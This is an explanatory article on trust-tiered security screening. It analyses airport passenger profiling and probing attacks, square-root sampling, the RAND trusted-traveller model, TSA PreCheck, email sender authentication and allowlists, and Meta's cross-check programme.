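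Before September 11, 2001, a CAPS flag affected only a passenger's checked luggage, which staff scanned for explosives. CAPS flagged only nine of the nineteen hijackers that day, and those flags didn't help because the hijackers carried their blades into the cabin. The FAA then applied the flags to the passengers themselves, so a flagged passenger might have to open their carry-on bags, answer questions or submit to a body search.

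### Sending unarmed people through first

Passengers could tell that they had been flagged. Charles Simonyi, a senior engineer at Microsoft, realised he had been when security staff unpacked and repacked all his carry-on bags on trip after trip.

Chakrabarti and Strauss argue that this visibility defeats the system even if the profile stays secret. A terrorist group sends an unarmed member on an ordinary flight to see whether he gets special treatment. If he does, the group tries someone else. Otherwise he flies again, and after he has passed several times the group sends him with a bomb. The probing flights carry little risk, because police have no reason to arrest an unarmed passenger, however high his score. The paper cites a *Newsweek* report that the September 11 hijackers had rehearsed by taking the same flights in the preceding weeks.

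To put numbers on this, the paper compares systems that can each afford to search 8% of passengers fully. A full search catches an armed attacker 75% of the time, and the basic check that everyone else gets catches one 25% of the time. Chakrabarti and Strauss say that they chose both values arbitrarily. If F is the attacker's chance of a full search, then

chance of arrest = 0.75 × F + 0.25 × (1 − F)

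Under random selection, F is 8% whatever the group does. The CAPS version in the paper picks 2% of passengers at random and 6% by profile, so F is 2% plus the chance that the profile flags the attacker. Probing pushes that chance towards zero. The first row of the table adds a case the paper doesn't work out, in which attackers don't probe and the profile flags half of them.

| System | Attacker's chance of a full search | Basic check catches | Attackers caught |
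|---|---|---|---|
| CAPS, no probing, profile flags half of attackers | 52% | 25% | 51% |
| Random selection | 8% | 25% | 29% |
| CAPS after unlimited probing | 2% | 25% | 26% |
| Random selection with a better basic check | 8% | 40% | 42.8% |

CAPS catches more attackers than random selection as long as the profile flags more than 6% of them. Once probing has brought that share down to zero, CAPS catches three percentage points fewer (the paper gives four, but its own figures yield three). The gap is small because the profile directs the searches of only 6% of passengers. The larger danger is that an operator who measured CAPS against attackers who don't probe would expect it to catch 51% of attackers, when it catches 26% of those who do. The only extra searches that still reach an attacker chosen because the profile doesn't flag them are the random 2%, which the commission had wanted for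 fairness.

The last row shows the largest gain because 92% of passengers get only the basic check. To reach 42.8% by adding random full searches instead, the airport would have to search about 36% of passengers. However, the paper doesn't estimate what a better basic check would cost, so we can't tell from this comparison how best to spend a budget. Improving the basic check slightly, so that it caught just over 28%, would offset the probing and bring the fully probed CAPS back to 29%.

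### How many probes it takes

Because no group can probe forever, Chakrabarti and Strauss simulated groups that attacked only after a set number of unflagged flights, from one to ten. They ran 7,000 simulated attacks for each number of probes and each assumption about the scores, with 75 other randomly generated passengers on every probing flight. CAPS did worse than random selection once a group required about four unflagged probes, and after six the threat index was useless.

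The accuracy of the profile made little difference. In one version, terrorists had an average score of 50 and other passengers 30. In a more accurate version, the averages were 70 and 20. The standard deviation was 20 in both. If CAPS flags the top 6% of ordinary scores, about seven in ten terrorists would pass a first flight under the less accurate profile and about one in six under the more accurate one. The better profile therefore uses up more recruits, because the group has to try about six people instead of one or two. But anyone who keeps passing has a low score under either profile, so the final attack isn't much harder.

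These results depend on several assumptions. The simulation gives both groups bell-shaped score distributions, because the real ones were secret. A member's score must stay about the same between the probes and the attack. The group also needs enough varied members to find one with a low score, and flagging one member must not draw attention to the others. Chakrabarti and Strauss thought the profile probably stayed fixed for long periods, since the Department of Justice reviewed it only periodically. A profile that changed often, or that linked people who knew each other, would be harder to probe.

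If the government insists on keeping CAPS, they recommend not letting passengers know whether they have been flagged. Staff could put flagged passengers' checked bags through a slower, more detailed scanner out of sight. At the checkpoint, passengers could walk through a combined metal detector and X-ray machine, and an officer could discreetly switch on the X-ray for those who were flagged.

The search for explosives is itself much harder to probe, because an attacker can test it only with a real explosive and faces arrest if the test fails. Content filters lack that protection, since someone who sends a malicious file as a test usually risks only an account, which may have been free, and can often learn the result by checking whether the message arrives.

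The paper's case studies are less convincing than its arithmetic. It praises Diana Dean, the US customs officer who stopped Ahmed Ressam in December 1999 on his way to bomb Los Angeles airport. Dean ordered a full search because Ressam seemed nervous during routine questions, and his false name had already passed a background check. Her case supports questioning everyone, but it also supports searching some people more thoroughly if the reason is how they behave on the day. The Israeli airline El Al combines the two, questioning every passenger and checking every carry-on bag before its staff decide who is a risk.

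### Square-root sampling

Random selection is hard to probe, but it does not account for real differences in risk. In *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, Press (2009) asked how strongly random checks should favour high-risk people if the estimates of risk were perfect.

There are N people, exactly one of whom is a terrorist, and person i is the terrorist with known probability p_i. Each search picks one person at random, choosing person i with probability q_i. Nobody keeps a record of earlier searches, so an innocent person can be picked repeatedly, like a traveller who passes through many airports.

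If person i is the terrorist, it takes 1/q_i searches on average to pick him, just as it takes six rolls on average for a die to show a particular number. Since he could be anyone, the overall average weights each case by its probability:

expected number of searches = the sum of p_i / q_i over all N people

Under uniform selection, every q_i is 1/N and the sum is N. Under selection in proportion to risk, every q_i equals p_i, so each of the N terms is 1 and the sum is again N. Proportional selection therefore does no better than uniform selection, even with perfect knowledge of everyone's risk. Press explains that it wastes effort by repeatedly searching the same high-risk innocent people.

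Increasing q_i slightly reduces the sum at a rate of p_i / q_i². If this rate is higher for one person than for another, moving some search probability from the second person to the first lowers the sum. The sum is therefore lowest when the rate is the same for everyone, which makes q_i proportional to the square root of p_i. The expected number of searches is then the square of the sum of the square roots of the p_i. Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013) prove in *Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations* that nothing lower is possible under these conditions.

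In an invented example, one of 100 people is a terrorist, and 10 of them are each nine times as likely to be him as any of the other 90. The two groups are equally likely to include him. Uniform selection and proportional selection both take 100 searches on average to find him. Under square-root selection, each high-risk person is searched three times as often as each low-risk person, and the average falls to 80. Badger, in *Hey TSA, Racial Profiling Doesn’t Work*, quotes a later article by Press in the magazine *Significance* that also matches nine times the risk with three times the searches.

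If a search of person i recognises a terrorist only with probability s_i, the best q_i is proportional to the square root of p_i / s_i. People on whom the search works badly should therefore be searched more often, as long as it sometimes works. Nobody whose risk is above zero should be exempt, because the expected number of searches becomes infinite if any such person is never searched.

### One chance or many

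Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, objects that Press minimises the wrong quantity, the time to find a terrorist. That makes sense if the terrorist keeps passing through checkpoints until someone selects him for a search. But a bomber needs to get through only once, so the airport should minimise the chance that he escapes detection at the first check. The best policy is then to search the riskiest people until the staff run out of time.

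In Meng's example, an airport has 880 passengers and enough staff to search 220 of them. Forty passengers each have a 1 in 100 chance of being the terrorist, 200 each have a 1 in 400 chance, and 640 each have a 1 in 6,400 chance. The middle column below gives Meng's results. The last column applies Chakrabarti and Strauss's argument to the same example. It assumes that the group has learned whom the airport searches least and sends one of those people.

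| Policy | Escapes the search if the risks are right | Escapes if the group sends someone from the least-searched group |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 75% | 75% |
| Square root | 33.75% | 87.5% |
| Highest risk first | 15% | 100% |

Press and Meng disagree about the middle column's importance, but both treat the risks as fixed. If attackers can choose freely among all the passengers, what matters is the lowest search probability in the population. With a fixed staff, that minimum is highest when everyone is equally likely to be searched, so uniform selection is best. Meng acknowledges that attackers may game any non-uniform policy but leaves this out of the calculation.

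Square-root selection can be a poor choice even against a terrorist who returns many times. In Meng's example, it searches a low-risk passenger only half as often as uniform selection does. After 15 checkpoints, the terrorist is slightly more likely to have escaped every search under square-root selection than under uniform. Press's formula minimises the average number of searches, not the chance that the terrorist is never searched.

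Square-root selection fits some content screening. For example, a company's security team may be able to investigate only a few accounts a day when an intruder has quietly taken over one of them, and the harm grows a little each day until someone investigates that account. If the team picks accounts at random and keeps no record of earlier picks, it should choose each account with probability proportional to the square root of its risk. If it can keep a list, it should do better by checking each account once, from highest risk to lowest. In the invented example of 100 people, this takes about 30 searches on average, compared with 80 for square-root selection.

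The formula doesn't fit a single email with a fraudulent invoice, which may do all its damage the first time it gets through. It also doesn't apply to an automatic filter that can score every message, because such a filter doesn't need to ration searches. The cost rule sets that filter's thresholds. Press's and Meng's results matter mainly for a second stage with limited capacity, such as human reviewers.

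Real estimates of risk are also much weaker than the ones in these examples. *Statistical profiling to predict the biosecurity risk presented by non-compliant international passengers* (2017) reports a survey in which officers' choices of whom to inspect were 1.3 times as efficient as random sampling. With an advantage that small, an operator loses little efficiency by making much of the selection random.

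### The RAND model of a trusted line

Chakrabarti and Strauss give the passengers outside CAPS's flagged group the same basic check under every policy except the improved one. Jackson and colleagues at RAND instead look at what happens if an airport takes effort away from trusted travellers and spends it on everyone else. They hold total resources fixed and use a formula from search theory for the chance of detecting a weapon:

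P(t) = 1 − e^(−γt)

Here t is the effort spent on one traveller and γ is a constant. Each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before. Real checkpoints change in jumps, for example when an airport replaces a metal detector with a body scanner, so the smooth curve is a simplification.

In the paper's main illustration, the existing check catches 60% of attackers and misses 40%. Half of all travellers join the programme, and the airport halves the effort it puts into screening each of them. This raises the miss rate in the trusted line from 40% to 63% (the square root of 0.4), so that line catches about 37% of attackers. The airport can then put 1.5 times the old effort into screening each remaining traveller. This lowers the miss rate in the public line to 25% (0.4 to the power of 1.5), so that line catches about 75%.

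Whether this is an improvement depends on where the attackers are. If s is the share of attackers in the trusted line, the programme breaks even when

0.632 × s + 0.253 × (1 − s) = 0.4

which gives s = 0.387. The airport catches more attackers than before as long as fewer than about 39% of them are in the trusted line. That line has 50% of the travellers, so membership has to be real evidence of lower risk. If attackers were no rarer among members than among other travellers, the airport would catch 56% overall instead of 60%, because the effort it removes was worth more than the effort it adds.

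The break-even share falls as the existing check improves. With the same half-and-half programme, it is about 31% if the check catches 80% of attackers and about 18% if it catches 95%. Jackson and colleagues also find that a trusted line is easier to justify where ordinary screening is poor. In the earlier example with two sources, a better detector likewise made tiered thresholds harder to justify.

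All of the improvement in detection comes from spending the saved effort on other travellers. If the airport instead uses the savings to cut staff or shorten queues, the public line still catches 60% of attackers and the trusted line catches 37%, so each attacker in the trusted line lowers the overall detection rate. With 10% of attackers in the trusted line, the airport would catch about 71% overall if it reinvested the effort and about 58% if it didn't. An operator may still prefer the savings, but the programme then reduces costs at some loss of security.

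In an automatic content filter, a higher threshold for trusted sources saves time for the people who review flagged items and spares honest senders annoyance, but it saves little computing. Under the cost rule, fewer false alarms are a benefit in themselves. If the operator also claims that the tiers catch more attacks, it should be able to show that reviewers now spend the saved time on less trusted sources.

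### Attackers who apply, dupe or recruit

Jackson and colleagues consider three ways terrorists could exploit the programme. A terrorist could apply for membership, trick or force a member into carrying a weapon, or recruit an existing member.

For the first, the model sends 100 attackers a year through screening that catches 80%, so 20 get through without a programme. The table shows how many get through when people who make half of all trips apply. The weaker background check rejects 70% of terrorist applicants and 20% of innocent ones, and the stronger check rejects 90% and 10%. (One heading in the paper gives 20% for the stronger check too, but its results fit 10%.)

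| Share of attackers who apply | Get through, weaker background check | Get through, stronger background check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9 | 7.5 |
| 5% | 9.8 | 7.8 |
| 25% | 13.3 | 8.9 |
| 50% | 16.7 | 10.4 |
| All | 19.6 | 13.3 |

The programme helps in every row of the table, but it needs a large membership. If applicants make only 10% of trips, a programme with the weaker check gives no benefit once a quarter of attackers apply.

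These figures are also best cases, because each assumes the airport has chosen the ideal reduction in screening for that number of terrorist applicants. A real airport wouldn't know that number. An airport that expected none might cut screening of members by 75%, the most the model allows. If every attacker then applied under the weaker check, about 26 would get through instead of 20. Jackson and colleagues therefore advise looking for designs that beat the old system whatever reduction the airport picks.

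The model optimistically assumes that rejected terrorists return to the public line and attack anyway, despite the stricter search there. A group that had read Chakrabarti and Strauss would send only its accepted members. It wouldn't need to probe, because a trusted traveller programme tells people whether they have been accepted. Against such a group, the weaker background check raises the number of applicants needed for each accepted member from one to about three, and the stronger check raises it to ten.

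How much that matters depends on what the group is short of. Under the weaker check, 100 recruits yield 30 accepted members. With members' screening cut by 75%, about 20 of those 30 would get through, the same number as before the programme. But a group that wants to carry out just one attack can send an accepted member, which raises its chance of getting through from 20% to 67%. People willing to die for a cause are scarce, so rejecting most of them is a serious obstacle. Attackers can easily get more email accounts, so a check that rejects 70% or even 90% of their accounts may only make them open more.

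A background check does not protect against the second route, since the member who carries the weapon is innocent. In 1986 Nezar Hindawi hid a bomb in his girlfriend's hand luggage without her knowledge. Jackson and colleagues therefore never let screening of members fall below a quarter of the normal effort, a figure they admit is arbitrary. If normal screening catches 80% of attackers, a quarter of the effort catches about 33%.

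The third route is for a member to become a terrorist after passing the background check. The main defence is to repeat the check. The paper cites research showing that roughly half of attacks by international terrorist groups take more than a month to prepare. Jackson and colleagues suggest one or two extra checks a year at unpredictable times, so that nobody can count on keeping trusted status for long. This might double or triple the programme's cost per member.

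Such checks are feasible because air travel is concentrated among frequent flyers. Using data from one airline's frequent-flyer programme, the paper estimates that 500,000 to 800,000 people make 10% of all US air trips, and that 10 million to 17 million make half of them. An airport can therefore reduce its screening workload considerably by vetting a small part of the population, starting with the most frequent travellers.

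The model leaves out routes that avoid the passenger checkpoint. Airport workers, for example, may reach secure areas after a modest background check and little screening. If a strict check on trusted travellers pushes attackers towards those jobs, better passenger screening won't stop them.

### TSA PreCheck

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began testing its own trusted traveller programme, PreCheck, in October 2011. The first members were frequent flyers chosen by airlines and people whom US Customs had already vetted for its border programmes. From December 2013, US citizens and permanent residents could join directly by paying a fee, giving their fingerprints and passing a background check. Members could keep their shoes, belts and light jackets on and leave laptops and small liquids in their bags. They usually walked through a metal detector instead of a body scanner.

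TSA wanted to give expedited screening to a quarter of passengers by the end of 2013 and half by the end of 2014. Too few people had enrolled to meet those targets, so it opened PreCheck lanes to people who hadn't. It used flight-booking data to classify some passengers as low risk for a particular trip. Under a practice called Managed Inclusion, it also sent people from the ordinary queue into PreCheck lanes after officers had watched their behavior, walked them past a sniffer dog or swabbed the hands of some of them for explosives.

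The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in December 2014 that TSA had not tested how well Managed Inclusion worked as a whole. A year earlier, GAO had reviewed research on detecting deception from behavior and found that people do about as well as chance or slightly better. TSA was therefore giving passengers a lighter search based partly on behavior checks that might have been little better than guessing.

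In January 2015, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, described PreCheck as a good idea that needed changes to its vetting and screening. In March 2015, the same office reported on a passenger who had received PreCheck screening despite convictions for serious crimes committed as a member of a domestic terrorist group. The passenger had never applied for PreCheck. TSA's automated assessment of the booking had assigned the status for that flight. A screening officer recognised the passenger from news coverage, which was better evidence than the PreCheck status, but the officer had no way within the system to act on it. The officer told a supervisor, who said to let the passenger continue through the PreCheck lane.

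The ordinary search had serious weaknesses too. In June 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had brought mock weapons or explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 tests. The tests covered checkpoints in general, so they don't show that PreCheck lanes were worse. In the RAND model, a baseline detection rate that low makes reallocating effort look safe, with a break-even share of about 49%. But even a well-run programme would catch only about 7% in the public line. Chakrabarti and Strauss's advice to improve the check that everyone gets is far more useful in that situation.

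Later in 2015, TSA stopped randomly assigning unvetted passengers to PreCheck lanes. In 2018, Congress directed the agency to reserve the lanes for members of trusted traveller programmes, with limited exceptions.

TSA didn't reliably shift the effort saved on trusted travellers to screening others, which was a condition of the RAND model. It had cut its screening staff in the years before 2016, partly because it expected PreCheck to make screening quicker. Fewer people enrolled than forecast, and in the spring of 2016 long queues formed at several large airports. TSA then hired more screeners and moved part-time staff to full-time work. PreCheck membership later grew, passing 20 million in August 2024.

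Membership lasts five years, but Jackson and colleagues begin to worry after six months that a member could turn to terrorism. TSA partly compensates by checking every passenger's name against government watchlists before each flight, but that helps only if the authorities already suspect the person. Certain criminal convictions disqualify applicants, and members can lose their status for breaking security rules, for example by bringing a gun to a checkpoint.

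The difference between standard and PreCheck lanes has also narrowed. In July 2025 TSA stopped requiring ordinary passengers to take off their shoes. Being able to keep them on had been one of the main reasons to join PreCheck. The agency doesn't guarantee any member expedited screening on any trip, and it still selects some members at random for a fuller search.

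## Email filtering: sender reputation and allowlists

Email's original design did not verify senders, so anyone can put any address in a message's From line. An operator who wants to filter trusted senders less strictly first has to establish who sent each message, as TSA checks a PreCheck member's identity before relying on their status.

Most mail filters combine evidence about the sender with evidence about the content, such as wording, links and attachments. Evidence about the sender includes the past behavior of the sending server and of the domain, the part of an address after the @ sign. It also includes allowlists of senders whose mail users or administrators have chosen to let through.

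### What SPF, DKIM and DMARC prove

The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) lets a domain's owner list the servers that may send its mail. The owner publishes the list in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's public directory of domains. When a server delivers a message, the receiving server looks up the list and checks whether the delivering server is on it. However, SPF checks the domain in the return address, which the delivering server provides before the message itself and recipients rarely see. A fraudster can use his own domain there, pass SPF and still write a supplier's address in the From line.

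DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) adds a digital signature that covers the body and some of the headers. The receiver checks it with a public key from the signing domain's DNS entry. A valid signature proves that the signing domain handled the message and that nobody has since changed the signed parts. But the signing domain doesn't have to match the domain in the From line, so a fraudster can sign with his own domain and put someone else's in the From line.

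Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance (DMARC) closes this gap. A message passes only if it passes SPF or DKIM for a domain that matches the one in the From line. Under strict alignment the two domains must be identical, while under relaxed alignment they only need to belong to the same organisation. The domain owner also publishes a request that receivers do nothing about messages that fail, quarantine them or reject them, but receivers don't have to comply.

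The table shows how five messages that name a supplier, or seem to, would normally fare.

| Message | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine invoice | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Supplier's address in the From line, fraudster's domain elsewhere | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Fraudster's own domain, one letter different from the supplier's | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Fraudster writing from the supplier's hijacked mailbox | Pass | Pass | Pass |
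| Genuine message through a mailing list that adds a footer | Pass, for the list's domain | Fail | Fail |

DMARC stops only the second message, and the legitimate message in the last row also fails its check. PowerDMARC's *DMARC RFC 9989, 9990, and 9991 Replace RFC 7489* notes that the current standard advises against a strict "reject" policy where mailing-list traffic is common. That standard dates from May 2026, when the IETF, which sets internet standards, moved DMARC onto its formal standards track (*IETF publishes updated DMARC specification*, 2026).

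A DMARC pass is evidence of who sent a message, but it is little evidence of whether the message is safe. Herr and Levine (2026), in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, state that a pass doesn't guarantee that delivering the message would be "safe or desirable". A pass is useful because the receiver can attach a reputation to the domain without worrying that forged messages have contributed to that reputation.

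### Adding points for the sender

SpamAssassin, an open-source filter from the Apache Software Foundation, combines evidence about a message's content and its sender. It runs hundreds of tests on each message. *Adjusting Rule Scores* explains that the filter adds up the scores of the tests that match and marks the message as spam if the total reaches a threshold. The default threshold is 5.0, which the SpamAssassin manual (2025) calls "quite aggressive". The manual suggests 8 or 10 for an internet provider with many customers.

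An honest retailer's newsletter might promise a "100% guaranteed" product and a money-back guarantee, and explain how to leave the mailing list. With all of SpamAssassin's main components switched on, its score file gives these features 2.699, 1.232 and 3.299 points respectively. If no other test matches, the total is 7.23 and SpamAssassin classifies the newsletter as spam.

SpamAssassin can adjust a message's score based on its sender. Validity, a company that certifies commercial senders, runs two lists that the filter can consult. SpamAssassin also comes with a default allowlist. A sender on it whose DKIM signature checks out gets −7.5 points, according to installed rule files posted on a forum run by cPanel, a maker of server software. For addresses that users list themselves, SpamAssassin's *60_welcomelist.cf* sets −100 for an allowlisted sender and +100 for a blocked one.

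| Sender | Points | Newsletter's total | Result | Content score needed for a spam verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 0 | 7.23 | Spam | 5 |
| On Validity's "safe" list | −2 | 5.23 | Spam | 7 |
| Certified by Validity | −5 | 2.23 | Not spam | 10 |
| On the default allowlist, with valid DKIM | −7.5 | −0.27 | Not spam | 12.5 |
| On the user's allowlist | −100 | −92.77 | Not spam | 105 |
| On the user's blocklist | +100 | 107.23 | Spam | −95 |

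The last column follows from moving the sender's points to the other side of the inequality. The filter marks a message as spam when

content score + sender points ≥ 5

which is the same as

content score ≥ 5 − sender points

Giving a sender −5 points has the same effect as raising that sender's threshold from 5 to 10, so an operator who adjusts scores for reputation is already using trust-tiered thresholds.

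Under the cost rule, the size of the credit should reflect how much rarer spam is from that sender and how much harm a miss would do. Suppose each point doubles the odds that a message is spam. A five-point credit then makes sense, if errors do equal harm, when the odds of spam from that sender are 32 times lower than usual. A 100-point credit would require odds about 10³⁰ times lower, which no sending record could show, so the −100 effectively turns off filtering for that sender.

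Most of the content scores have a better basis, because the project's developers ran the tests on large collections of mail and had an algorithm choose scores that would flag roughly one harmless message in 2,500 at the default threshold. They fitted separate sets of scores for different configurations, which reduces the risk of counting the source twice. For example, one test adds points if the sending server's name looks like that of a home internet connection. With the filter's Bayesian component off, this test adds 2.639 points when the filter can't consult outside services but only 0.363 when it can, because public blocklists already cover many of the same servers.

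### Mistakes in allowlists

The simplest allowlists match the address in a message's headers without verifying it. SpamAssassin's manual recommends against this because spammers can easily forge an address, and it points users to a version that first confirms the sender with SPF or DKIM. Rspamd, another open-source filter, can also require authentication, and its strict mode raises the spam score of a message that claims to come from an allowlisted domain but fails the check. This is sensible because a failed claim to be a trusted sender is more suspicious than no claim.

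Authentication shouldn't earn much credit by itself. According to the comments in SpamAssassin's *25_dkim.cf*, scores for a valid signature should stay low because any sender can arrange to have one. An administrator using a different scoring add-on ran into this problem when a customer started receiving a lot of obvious spam. Invader Zim reports in *DKIM check passes, -30 spam score* that the add-on gave the messages 30 points of credit for passing SPF and 20 for passing DKIM, which outweighed everything in their content.

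A large credit also makes small errors more harmful. cPanel describes users who tried to allowlist one domain but typed a space after the asterisk in the entry. In its example, a spam message scored −86.4 points after the allowlist subtracted 100. The other tests had therefore given it about 13.6 points, well over twice the default threshold. With a credit of 5 points, the filter would still have caught it.

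SpamAssassin can train its Bayesian filter on messages that its other tests have classified, but it ignores the allowlist's points when choosing which messages to train on. Otherwise, it could train on spam from a mistakenly trusted sender as an example of harmless mail, which would make the filter worse at recognising the same spam from other senders.

Lists run by other organisations need checking too. SpamAssassin's *Temporarily Reduce DNSWL scores for 3.3.0 release* (2009) proposed cutting the credit for servers on a public allowlist called DNSWL, after weekly test runs showed a small but steady number of errors among servers in its low and medium trust tiers. The list's three tiers were then worth −1, −4 and −8 points. They are now worth −0.7, −2.3 and −5, and administrators have to switch them on by hand.

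An optional plugin for SpamAssassin replaces fixed lists with each sender's long-term average score. By default, it moves a new message's score halfway towards that average. If the retailer's past messages averaged 1 point, the newsletter's 7.23 becomes about 4.1 and it gets through. For a sender with an average of M, a message is marked as spam if its content scores at least 10 − M. The retailer's threshold therefore rises from 5 to 9, but a message that reaches 9 is still marked as spam.

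### How much reputation tells a filter

In *Detecting Spammers with SNARE* (2009), Shuang Hao and colleagues measured how well a filter could identify spammers without reading their messages. They used labelled data from a commercial spam-filtering system and gave a classifier only network-level information, such as the distance between sender and receiver and how close the sender's internet address was to those of other mail senders. The classifier caught about 70% of spammers with a false positive rate below 0.3%, which was about as good as the blocklists of the time.

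These error rates imply that a flag is much stronger evidence than the absence of one. Spammers were at least 230 times as likely as legitimate senders to be flagged (0.7 divided by 0.003), so a flag multiplies the odds of spam by at least that much. The absence of a flag only divides the odds by about 3.3, because 30% of spammers were not flagged. A long, verified history would be better evidence than the absence of a flag, but this difference is a reason to let a bad reputation add many points and a good one remove only a few.

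The study didn't measure how much sender reputation adds to a content filter, but its figures allow a rough upper estimate. If a content filter misses 10% of spam and the two methods make independent mistakes, blocking whatever either one flags would cut the misses to 3%. Their mistakes probably overlap, so the gain would be smaller. Blocking this way would also raise the false positive rate by up to 0.3 percentage points, more than seven times SpamAssassin's target of one in 2,500. This favours counting reputation towards a message's total spam score over blocking mail on reputation alone.

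### The rules for bulk senders

Gmail and Yahoo have required more of large senders since February 2024. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as one that sends close to 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. These senders must use both SPF and DKIM, match at least one of them to the From line, publish a DMARC policy and let people unsubscribe from marketing email with one click. Google also tells them to keep the share of messages users report as spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. Yahoo has similar rules and a complaint limit of 0.3%, but it doesn't publish the volume that makes someone a bulk sender.

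Enforcement has since changed more than the rules. Spam Resource's *Google warns* (2025) reported that Gmail kept its requirements the same in November 2025 but began to reject more of the mail that broke them, sometimes permanently. According to Warmy, a company that sells help with email delivery, Microsoft started rejecting non-compliant bulk mail to Outlook.com and its other consumer services in May 2025.

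Authentication is a minimum requirement for bulk mail, so even a popular sender must sign its messages. Complaints, by contrast, have a graduated effect on delivery, according to Google, with harm starting when the complaint rate exceeds 0.1% and growing at 0.3%. A sender above 0.3% also can't get Google's help with delivery problems until its rate has stayed below 0.3% for seven consecutive days.

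A low complaint rate is weak evidence that a sender's next attachment is safe, because complaints mostly reflect how often a sender annoys people. People report newsletters they are tired of, but they may not report a convincing fake invoice until after they have paid it.

### Senders without a history

The newsletter in the SpamAssassin example reaches the inbox if a certified retailer sends it and goes to spam if a new retailer sends the same text. The new retailer may be just as honest, but the filter has no record of it.

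Chance also makes complaint limits harder on small senders. Suppose users complain about exactly 0.1% of a company's messages on average, independently of one another. If the company sends 5,000 messages a day, it will reach the 0.3% limit, or 15 complaints, on about one day in 4,400. If it sends 1,000, it will reach the limit, now three complaints, on about one day in 12. Google's rules apply mainly to larger senders, but a sender classed as bulk keeps that status permanently. A shop that once mailed 5,000 people and now sends 300 messages a day would exceed the limit with a single complaint.

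New domains also get less time to correct mistakes, because Google applies its penalties faster to domains that hadn't sent more than 5,000 messages a day before the rules. It also advises senders to increase their volume gradually. Spammers often register new domains and abandon them quickly, so there is reason for caution. A volume limit is fairer to an honest newcomer than a low content threshold, because the first messages get through and the sender can start to build a record. It also limits how much spam a new domain can send before complaints arrive.

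### Attacks from real accounts

These measures do little against an attacker who has taken over an established account. The message comes from the right server with a valid signature, DMARC passes, and any allowlist entry for the account still applies. SpamAssassin's authenticated allowlist would give the attacker's message the same 100 points of credit as one from the account's owner.

In *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (2019), Grant Ho and colleagues studied phishing emails sent from hijacked employee accounts, using 113 million emails sent by employees of 92 organisations. In a random sample of these organisations, 14% had at least one such incident within seven months. The researchers estimated that at least 11% of the attackers went on to take over another employee's account. These figures are probably too low, because they include only attacks that the study's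 detector found or that users reported.

The detector checked whether the recipients were an unusual group for that sender, whether the wording resembled phishing and whether a link led to a rarely seen domain. It found hundreds of phishing emails while raising fewer than four false alarms per million messages. So an organisation can screen mail from its own staff without overwhelming its security team with alerts, provided that the detector compares each message with the account's normal behaviour instead of trusting it because of which account sent it.

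The FBI received 21,442 complaints about business email compromise in 2024, with reported losses of about $2.77 billion, or roughly $129,000 each. These include cases where the fraudster only imitated an address, so the figures don't isolate the cost of hijacked accounts, and people are probably more likely to report large losses. But if a false alarm costs $10 of someone's time and a miss costs $129,000, the cost rule says to flag a payment request once the probability of fraud exceeds about 1 in 13,000, and few suppliers send enough mail to show that their risk is lower than that.

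### Verdicts that override an allowlist

In Microsoft's business email service, an allowlist entry for a sender overrides a verdict of spam or ordinary phishing, but not one of malware or "high confidence phishing", according to Microsoft's *Create allow entries directly in the Tenant Allow/Block List*. Mail with either of the last two verdicts normally goes to quarantine, where by default only administrators can manage it.

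Microsoft's *Secure by default* says that Microsoft had always treated malware this way and extended the policy to high-confidence phishing. The policy now covers administrators' lists of allowed senders and domains, users' "safe senders", IP allowlists and custom mail flow rules. Microsoft introduced it one type of allowlist at a time to avoid surprising customers. A reader commenting on Office 365 IT Pros' *EOP Escalates the Fight Against High-Confidence Phish* (2020) had set up a rule to bypass spam filtering for a mailbox and found that some messages still went to quarantine.

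A message from an unknown sender has to score below the threshold for ordinary phishing, while one from an allowlisted sender only has to score below the higher threshold for high-confidence phishing. SpamAssassin's −100 score adjustment for allowlisted senders effectively removes this upper limit. Microsoft gives two main reasons for its limit. Its allowed-sender lists had become so broad that they did more harm than good, and users were 30 times more likely to click a malicious link in the junk folder than in quarantine.

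The policy has a few exceptions:

- Organisations can let simulated phishing messages through to test their staff.
- Security teams can have mailboxes that receive everything unfiltered, which suits an office where harmless mail is full of malware samples.
- If an organisation routes its incoming mail through another company's filter first, its allowlists can still override a high-confidence phishing verdict.
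- Administrators can report a false positive and temporarily allow similar messages. Entries for addresses, domains, files and links last 30 days by default, and Microsoft then removes or extends them. Entries for spoofed senders never expire by default.

The third exception is the most worrying, because an organisation that adds a second filter for extra safety may not realise that its old allowlists fully apply again. The 30-day limit is a better idea because it lets an administrator fix a mistake without creating another permanent exemption that people forget.

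Microsoft says its false positive rate for high-confidence phishing is low but gives no figure. Check Point's *Override Microsoft’s High Confidence False Positive Phishing* says that customers have found many of these verdicts to be wrong and that administrators spend a lot of time releasing the messages. Check Point, which sells a competing product, gives no rate either. Both claims could be true. If a company receives a million harmless messages a month and Microsoft wrongly quarantines one in 10,000, administrators have 100 messages to release. If the filter also catches 200 real attacks, a third of its phishing verdicts are wrong.

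The miss rate matters more for hijacked accounts. If a supplier's hijacked mailbox sends a known virus, that will probably trigger the override, but a request to use a new bank account, with no link or attachment, may never receive a high-confidence verdict. The company can still catch that fraud by calling the supplier on a number it already has before changing any payment details.

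## Meta's cross-check: lighter enforcement for listed accounts

Email filters usually trust a sender more if its earlier mail was harmless. Since 2013 Meta, the company behind Facebook and Instagram, has also kept lists of accounts that get lighter enforcement, but it chose many of them because mistakes in moderating their posts would have serious consequences. Under its cross-check programme, a listed account's post stays up for further review after Meta's systems classify it as breaking the rules. Meta removes most other users' posts as soon as they are classified this way.

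The programme became widely known in September 2021, when the Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee. According to the Journal, some listed users could avoid any penalty by deleting or editing a violating post within 24 hours. Meta's Oversight Board, a group of outsiders that reviews the company's moderation decisions, had asked about special treatment months earlier while considering the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts. *Facebook oversight board rebukes company over VIP program* (Hou, 2021) reports that the company had told the Board that cross-check covered only a "small number" of decisions.

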